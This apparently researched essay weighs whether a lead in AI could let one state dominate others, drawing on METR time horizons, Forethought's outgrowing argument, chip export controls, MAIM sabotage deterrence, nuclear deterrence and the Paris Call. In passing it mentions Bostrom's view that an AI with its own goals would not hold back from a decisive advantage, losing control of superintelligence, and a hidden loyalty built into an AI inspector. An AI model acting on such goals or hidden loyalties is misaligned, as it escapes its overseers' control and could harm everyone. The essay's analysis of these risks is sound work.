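METR tracks AI progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks an AI system completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. At that rate, the leader's horizon is 2^(lag/3.6) times the follower's, with the lag in months, so a six-month lag makes it about 3.2 times as long. The table also shows the gap for the same lags if the horizon doubled every two months.

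| Lag | Gap if horizons double every 3.6 months | Gap if they double every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| **6 months** | 3.2 times | 8 times |
| **9 months** | 5.7 times | 23 times |

A nine-month lead in AI is realistic. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall nine months behind their competitors.

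The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

It is harder to say how much advantage a threefold gap in time horizon gives. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This irregularity matters less for current systems because it lies mainly between 2 and 30 minutes, and the best public models now have horizons of many hours.

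A more serious problem is that extrapolating from METR's data may overstate how well AI does real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for its internal research work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied, so a six-month lead may produce much less than a threefold gap in real research.

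These figures don't measure a state's power. A country whose models are six months behind will match today's best models in six months, and it keeps the same army, factories and population in the meantime. The lag is dangerous only if the leader can use that time to do something the follower cannot later undo. Cyrus did this when he took Sardis before Croesus's allies arrived, but he already had an army in the field.

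### Outgrowing the rest of the world

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a slower route. In an ordinary economy, extra output buys more machines but not many more workers, because populations grow slowly. If AI and robots could do every job, a state could use its output to build more labour, rather than adding workers by conquest as Assyria and Qin did. The new labour would produce more output, and growth would keep accelerating.

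Faster and faster growth magnifies an early lead. Forethought illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. In this equation, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2 and initially grows by 4 per cent a year, while another starts with 1 and initially grows by 2 per cent. After 20 years the first country's output is 10 and the second's is about 1.7, so a twofold lead has become sixfold. After 24 years it is 26-fold. The equation gives the first country infinite output in year 25, which is impossible, so physical limits must slow growth before then.

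A state's lead can become overwhelming even if its growth rate stays constant. The table starts with a state that produces a quarter of world output, about as much as the United States, and shows its share under three assumptions.

| Years | It grows 30% a year, the rest 3% | The same, but the rest also reach 30% after three years | It grows 4.3% a year, the rest 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 25% | 25% | 25% |
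| **5** | 52% | 40% | 26% |
| **10** | 77% | 40% | 27% |
| **15** | 92% | 40% | 29% |

In the first case, the state passes half of world output in just under five years and 90 per cent in about 14. Qin took roughly a century to go from being one of seven large kingdoms to holding half the territory in the system, and another 36 years to absorb the rest. If Qin began with a seventh of the land, the ratio of its land to everyone else's rose by about 1.8 per cent a year on average over that century. In the example, the ratio of the leader's output to everyone else's rises by 26 per cent a year. This compares land with output, and Qin's exact share in 356 BCE is unknown, but the difference in speed is very large. Qin's rivals had several generations to recognise the danger, while the rivals in the example have less than five years before the leader outproduces them all combined.

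In the second case, the leader's share depends heavily on the others continuing to grow slowly. If they match the leader's growth rate after three years, its share stops rising at 40 per cent. If growth accelerates, however, a fixed delay matters more as time passes. A country one year behind has half the leader's output when output doubles every year, but only about a four-thousandth when it doubles every month.

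The third case uses a more conventional forecast. Francesco Filippucci and three colleagues estimated AI's effect from its productivity gains on individual tasks, the share of each industry's work it can help with, and how fast firms will adopt it. According to Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026), their estimate implies that AI adds about 1.3 percentage points a year to American output growth. If only the leader received this boost, it would need almost 90 years to reach half of world output. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly. The outgrowing argument therefore depends on AI that replaces nearly all human work, including physical work.

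The Industrial Revolution is the obvious precedent. Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, according to Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*. Forethought says Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States already produces a quarter of world output, so its share cannot rise eightfold. The comparison works only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3.

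Britain's industrial rise is a weaker precedent than it looks for one state overtaking all the others. The economist Angus Maddison estimates that its share of world output grew from about 1 per cent in 1500 to 9 per cent in 1870. That growth took more than three centuries, and Britain's share never came near half. Germany and the United States then copied its industries and overtook it.

Countries that trade share in each other's growth, so the larger trading bloc grows faster. If the United States cut itself off with a quarter of world output, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought therefore concludes that to overtake the rest of the world, a country must first reach half of world output or lead a bloc that does, as the United States could already do with its allies. It must then stop its technology from spreading, which would take a large and well-coordinated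 effort.

### Growth that alarms nobody

A state can outgrow the others without breaking a treaty or taking territory, so its rivals never face the invasion that might have united them. In the first case of the table, the rest of the world is still 56 per cent richer after 15 years. Each state that joined an embargo would lose its trade with the leader, while a state that stayed out could take over the business its neighbours gave up. This is Olson's free-rider problem without the fear of invasion that sometimes overcomes it. The sea powers that Levy and Thompson studied, which cared more about markets than land, also provoked few coalitions.

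Other governments might still react to their relative decline. Growth of 30 per cent a year would be far more conspicuous than Qin's reforms were. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) already compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and describes how the Trump administration is laying the groundwork for American dominance in AI. A rival that took this seriously could resort to sabotage or force while it still had the means. Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its analysis, so its economic conclusion doesn't account for other states using force to stop the leader.

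Members of a winning bloc would also have reason for caution, because some of them could be overtaken next. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of output, 51 of whom band together and outgrow the other 49. 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to begin, much as the states in Niou and colleagues' model hesitate to destroy a partner they may need later. Forethought replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. The second reply is stronger, but it applies only if one country reaches half of world output without its allies.

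### Chips, electricity and factories

No country could sustain this growth alone at present. Any leader would need Taiwan's chip plants and the Dutch machines in them. China refines most of the world's rare earths and generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

Forethought thinks a leader could overcome this dependence. If trade suddenly stopped, every country's output might fall by two-thirds, but a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. It could threaten to stop trading to get better terms, or gradually become self-sufficient. This assumes that a break in trade would hurt every country equally. A leader whose growth came from AI would lose its supply of new chips, while the countries that made them would lose a customer, so the leader might well suffer more.

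Trade could also spread the gains. In Forethought's example, American AI systems instruct workers in German factories on how to build robots, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American companies might keep much of the profit, but the robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation there.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues instead that once AI systems do all the research, no human employees will know the secrets, so spies will have nobody to recruit. Even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. These conditions would be very hard to meet, however, because a small nation would have few chips, power stations or soldiers of its own.

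Forethought calculated how long a single company would need to overtake everyone else in physical capital. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as factories and machines, so a company that acquired $1 trillion of it would need nine doublings. That would take nine months at one doubling a month, or almost nine years at one doubling a year, which was Forethought's original estimate for the period just after AI matches human abilities. Forethought has since become more open to the monthly rate, assuming a burst of progress in AI software comes first.

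If a leader got far enough ahead, it could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A state with 90 per cent of world output might take 90 per cent of the solar system's energy and keep that share even after other states caught up in technology. Qin gained in a similar way from the Sichuan basin, although the basin bordered its own territory.

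### A military lead

A military lead could bring domination sooner than economic growth, but its conditions are harder to meet. AI would have to produce much better weapons, cyberattacks or intelligence. The state would have to build and deploy enough of these capabilities before its rivals caught up, which takes factories and time. And they would have to work against states that can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

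The American monopoly on atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949 is probably the closest any state has come to a decisive strategic advantage through a single technology. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army might have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. American leaders did not use the bomb to impose a world government. The episode is evidence against the idea that a technical lead soon leads to domination, though a lead in AI could bring a lead in many kinds of weapons at once.

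Europe's industrial powers used better technology to conquer territory overseas. Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42 with steamships and a fairly small army, but took only Hong Kong and trading rights. It came to govern most of the Indian subcontinent, where its armies had about five Indian soldiers for every British one by 1857. Britain won battles in both places with better technology, but it could rule India because Indians supplied most of the troops, officials and taxes.

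Earlier conquerors depended on local officials and soldiers, who could change sides. AI might remove that dependence by monitoring the population, running government offices and directing armed robots, which would make occupation much cheaper. This is speculative, but such systems would do more than a new missile to help one state absorb others, because they would let a conqueror profit from hostile territory that now costs more to hold than it yields.

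### From a lead to rule over others

Even a state that produced 90 per cent of world output would not necessarily govern the world. In 2024 the United States produced about 88 per cent of the combined output of itself, Canada and Mexico. Both neighbours are still independent, make their own laws and sometimes defy Washington, though they have to consider American wishes in almost everything they do. But the United States had taken about half of Mexico's territory by 1848, when its lead was much smaller. How a dominant state uses its power depends on its aims as well as its share of output.

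Bostrom listed several reasons why a human organisation might not use a decisive strategic advantage. Its leaders might be unsure that they had one, fear the consequences of failure, or be unable to agree. He thought an AI with goals of its own would be less likely to hold back.

Disagreement at home would also make it harder for a country to deliberately outgrow the rest of the world. American companies want to sell abroad, and Forethought expects many Americans to object to making other democracies poorer for the sake of dominance. In Møller's account, nobles and towns similarly held back Europe's kings. A small group that seized power and replaced officials and workers with obedient AI systems would need much less consent. Forethought names such a coup as one way a country could become united enough to shut out the rest of the world.

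## What could keep several AI powers in balance

A state that led in AI would still face rivals that could copy its technology, sabotage its projects, ally against it or, in some cases, retaliate with nuclear weapons. The states that Assyria, Qin and Rome absorbed also tried copying, sabotage and alliances, usually too late or with too little help, but they could not threaten nuclear retaliation.

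### Copying the leader

Rulers in the ancient systems were slow to emulate one another because they had to copy institutions. Chu's nobles killed the minister who tried to reform the state, and Philip V of Macedon admired Rome's generosity with citizenship but could not match it. An AI model is much easier to copy because it consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights file and enough chips can run the model.

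Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to American ones. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of capability, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

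Comparisons of test scores make the race look almost even. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a Stanford report from the spring that put the two countries' best models 2.7 per cent apart. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a new record low of about 3 per cent in October. The spring figure is lower than October's "record", which shows that these percentages were measured differently. The lag in months is more useful here, because a small gap in scores can hide a large difference on harder work when both models answer nearly every question correctly.

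How well Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, compares with its rivals depends heavily on the choice of test. Across 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published itself, it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). British and American government testers found it significantly worse at hacking than the latest frontier models (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*), and hacking probably matters more to the balance of power than the average score. All these tests use released models, so a company that keeps its best model to itself may be further ahead than these results indicate.

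The easiest way to copy a model is to download it, which is possible when its developer publishes the weights. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same lag from a study by Mozilla. A country with enough chips could therefore stay within several months of the frontier without doing its own research, as long as companies keep publishing their weights.

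Developers can also copy a closed model through distillation. They send it many questions and train their own model to give similar answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fake accounts. Distillation transfers much of a model's skill, but a developer who relied on it alone would always be behind. Stealing the weights would be faster, since the thief would have the whole model at once.

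### How chip controls slow copying

All three methods require chips, and the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China since October 2022. It relaxed the policy in January 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, officials stopped refusing licences by default for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to judge each application separately.

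Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. BIS, a bureau of the Commerce Department, issued a rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, that it says is meant to stop them from getting round the export restrictions this way (BIS 2026). In May, BIS had already said in guidance that chips for a Chinese company's foreign branches needed a licence.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power, to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. That limit equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are rated at about 15,800 units each. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve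 such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Because of the risk of smuggling, the rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Suppose each new model is four months behind the frontier when it comes out. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its lag reaches ten months before the next release and averages seven. If it releases one every year, the lag reaches 16 months and averages ten. China's overall lag would increase by less, because other Chinese companies release models in between.

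American companies are also making distillation harder. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay of GLM-5.5, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to both these efforts and the chip rule. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* is even more pessimistic. But AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises data from the research firm of that name, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China despite the controls. That would power about a million H100s, if each uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train their models at home and serve customers from data centres abroad.

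After defeating Antiochus III, Rome took his warships and elephants under the Treaty of Apamea. The United States can withhold AI chips from China without first defeating it in a war, because the United States and its partners control most of the supply. If these export controls work, they weaken emulation as a check on American power. They also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, and this American advantage would end if it succeeded. Earlier restrictions had already pushed Chinese companies towards cheaper, openly published models, as DW notes.

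### The threat of sabotage

According to the *Shiji*, the state of Han sent an engineer around 246 BCE to talk Qin into digging an enormous canal, hoping to use up the men and money Qin needed for war. Qin discovered the plot, finished the canal anyway and grew richer from the land it watered.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think sabotage would work much better against AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed.

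The argument starts from the danger that one state could use superintelligence to dominate the others, or lose control of it and harm everyone. Rivals who saw this coming would act before it happened. They could spy on the project, secretly tamper with it, attack its data centres and power supply with malware, and finally bomb them. Even a weaker power could do serious damage, because frontier AI needs large, fixed and fragile facilities. Each government knows that its own projects are just as exposed, so it holds back from an open bid for dominance.

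Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing the situation states are already in, not calling for attacks. To make it safer, they suggest that governments tell each other in advance what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections.

Most published critics doubt that a threat of sabotage would be clear or believable enough. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that nobody has defined which AI projects would justify sabotage, and that rivals could not monitor compliance with such a limit. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* lists several features of nuclear deterrence that AI lacks. A state usually knows who has launched missiles at it, but might never learn who corrupted a training run. It may also be unable to retaliate in kind, and the sabotage might achieve little.

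*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic to mutual deterrence, because it would slow AI development on both sides instead of speeding it up as a race does. But the paper expects sabotage only to delay advanced AI, and it warns of escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other covert methods, rivals could threaten them only with missiles.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They argue that states will threaten sabotage in any case, so it is better to agree on rules for it. This is a good reason to prepare for such threats, but it does not show that the threats would succeed.

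Attacks on nuclear programmes are the nearest precedent for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Both targets were much weaker than the countries behind the attacks. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 but let it test a bomb. Sabotage has mostly protected strong states from weak ones, but MAIM requires the weaker power to threaten the leader.

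### Would rivals see the moment to act?

Qin's neighbours could count the cities they had lost to it, yet until the 280s BCE most of them feared another state more. Progress in AI can be harder for rivals to see, because much of it happens inside companies. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) depends on reliable observation and that its proponents underestimate how hard this is. Satellites can photograph a data centre and its power station, but they can't show whether the AI inside has taken over its developers' research.

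Even friendly observers have trouble judging how fast a company's AI is improving. METR needed three months inside Anthropic to estimate this, and the result surprised professional forecasters.

False alarms are a further problem. Suppose that one large AI project in 20 is truly dangerous, and that a rival's spies recognise 80 per cent of the dangerous projects but also mistake 10 per cent of the harmless ones for dangerous. Out of 1,000 projects, they would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A government that attacked after every alarm would hit a harmless project seven times out of ten. If it waited for better evidence, it might act too late.

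Spying could reduce this uncertainty. If China could steal an advanced American model, as Lifland and colleagues expect, it could presumably also find out what the model does. Rivals today know more about each other than Lydia knew about Persia, but they may have to decide within months.

### Nuclear retaliation

A nuclear power can destroy its conqueror's cities after losing a war, which no state in the ancient systems could do. Nuclear weapons would not stop a leading power from outgrowing its rivals economically, but they make it extremely dangerous to go from dominating those rivals to absorbing them.

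Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence could remove the protection that nuclear weapons provide. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might disable them, and better defences might stop the remaining missiles. A lead of a year or two could then be decisive even against a nuclear power.

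Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani were more sceptical in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*. They looked at whether AI could locate hidden weapons, paralyse the systems that control them or shoot down missiles, and concluded that nuclear deterrence would probably survive. An attacker would have to succeed almost perfectly on its first attempt, and its enemy could add decoys and new weapons beforehand.

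The table shows how hard this is for an attack on 100 mobile launchers, assuming the attacker has the same, independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| **99%** | 1 | 37% |
| **99.9%** | 0.1 | 90% |

Even an attacker that destroyed 99 launchers out of 100 would probably suffer retaliation. But this depends heavily on the assumption that launchers are lost independently of one another. An attack on the command system could disable many at once, and AI is improving fastest in software.

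Deterrence could also become dangerous even if it still worked. A government that feared for its arsenal might build more warheads or prepare to launch them on the first warning of an attack, which would make accidental war more likely. A government that expected to lose its deterrent within two years would have a reason to strike the leader's AI projects now. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's assessment is more convincing for the next few years, because sensors, interceptors and drones take time to build. Aschenbrenner's scenario requires a leader that can also mass-produce new weapons before anyone reacts.

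### Coalitions without the superpowers

In the state systems that one power absorbed, alliances failed because members fought each other, arrived late or took bribes to leave. Today's largest AI coalition supports the leading state, the United States. In November 2026 the United States and its partners signed a declaration in San Francisco to protect the materials, components and know-how behind AI, along with ports and energy supplies. The pact may help to check China, but it makes the United States harder to catch in AI. Sputnik's *美国与其他九个国家签署保护人工智能技术的宣言* (2026), a Chinese-language report by Russian state media, lists nine partners: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) counts eight and stresses risks involving China.

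Other proposals would have middle powers act together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Adrien Abecassis and colleagues, suggests that they pool money, chips and researchers to build frontier models of their own. In the same year, Alex Amadori and three colleagues proposed that middle powers agree to prevent superintelligence and use trade restrictions to press the superpowers to join them.

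These countries have bargaining power. Frontier chips depend on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. In 2024 the world outside the United States and China produced 57 per cent of global output at market exchange rates. But Qin conquered its six rivals even though together they still held about half the territory in 257 BCE. The United States can offer chips, access to its best models or military protection to any middle power that agrees to stay out, much as Qin offered land to Chu. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American support for their security, so they would find it very hard to refuse.

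A coalition that only asked for safer AI would be easier to form. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that on 21 September 2026, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced systems. France did not sign, but organised its own declaration seven weeks later.

### What the Paris Call requires

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. Its text (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026) commits signers to develop common methods for testing frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings. They also promise to warn each other of serious incidents and to give whistleblowers confidential channels. Developers agree to disclose known risks and to have ways to shut down models under their control,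 including during training and internal use.

The declaration requires very little. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them plenty of room to refuse. The declaration sets no limit on what anyone may build, no deadlines and no penalties, and it gives no country the right to inspect another's data centres. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian government's copy omits the word.

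The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signers and notes that others may still join. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Japan's Sakana AI, for a total of nine governments and nine companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it has no means of enforcement. The declaration could still make accidents less likely, because a company that can shut down its own model is safer than one that can't. But the company would control the shutdown, so the declaration would not restrain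 a government that wants to use the model against its rivals.

### Could AI make promises easier to check?

Ancient rulers had few ways to make a promise believable. The kings of the Warring States exchanged relatives as hostages, but Qin besieged Zhao's capital while the First Emperor's father was a hostage in Zhao.

Most proposals for verified limits on AI rely on keeping track of chips, which are physical objects made in a handful of factories. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement in 2025 under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, inspect how owners use their chips, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 calculations. The American chip rule allows 760 H100s without a licence, and at a typical efficiency they could perform that many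 calculations in less than six weeks. Inspectors would therefore have to find fairly small clusters.

Yonadav Shavit described in 2023 how inspectors might check what a chip has been doing. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The chip's owner would have to provide a record of the training that produced those weights, and inspectors would rerun parts of it to see whether the results matched. They would also need an almost complete list of chips, because any in a secret data centre would go unchecked.

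AI might help with the most delicate part of an inspection, which is examining code that governments do not want foreign experts to read. An AI inspector could examine the code on site, report only whether the owner had broken the agreement, and then be erased. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend something like this. Both sides would first have to solve part of the verification problem, because they would need to be sure that nobody had built a hidden loyalty into the inspector.

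Research is harder to limit than hardware. If developers discover a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, an existing limit on computing power becomes ten times looser than intended. AI-assisted inspection could make an agreement on chips reasonably reliable, but it would do much less to stop a discovery from spreading by word of mouth. Catching a violation also helps only if the other signers are willing to respond, and the free-rider problem arises again because each may prefer to leave the response to others.

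### Is a balance worth having?

The philosopher William MacAskill gives an argument for several independent powers in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He worries about value lock-in, in which one set of values prevails and then lasts for an extremely long time. One of his examples is China, where many schools of thought competed during the Warring States period. The First Emperor suppressed most of them, and a later dynasty made Confucianism its official doctrine, which remained influential for some two thousand years. An AI that never aged and could watch every citizen might preserve a ruler's beliefs much longer, and nobody knows today which beliefs should last that long.

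Independent powers make this outcome less likely, since people can compare them, criticise one from the safety of another and sometimes move between them. But having several powers does not guarantee diversity. Two dictatorships with AI police could each fix their own values permanently, and competition could force all states to adopt the same harsh methods, as it did among the Warring States.

Others fear the competition itself. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can skip safety precautions to finish sooner. A team three months ahead of a rival that takes no precautions can spend up to three months on testing without falling behind, but if the two are level, any testing may lose it the race. In the model, the danger can increase with more teams, more hostility between them, or better information about each other's progress.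 The effect of better information is a problem for plans like MAIM that depend on rivals watching each other, although the model includes neither sabotage nor treaties.

*Against racing to AGI* accepts that a rival's decisive advantage would be dangerous but favours deterrence and cooperation over racing, which could preserve several powers while slowing them all. This seems better than either an all-out race or a deliberate attempt by one state to win it. Developers are most likely to take a fatal shortcut while they are still learning to control these systems, and a permanent ruler could do damage that lasts as long as civilisation. An agreement that reduced both risks would have to include the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Call.
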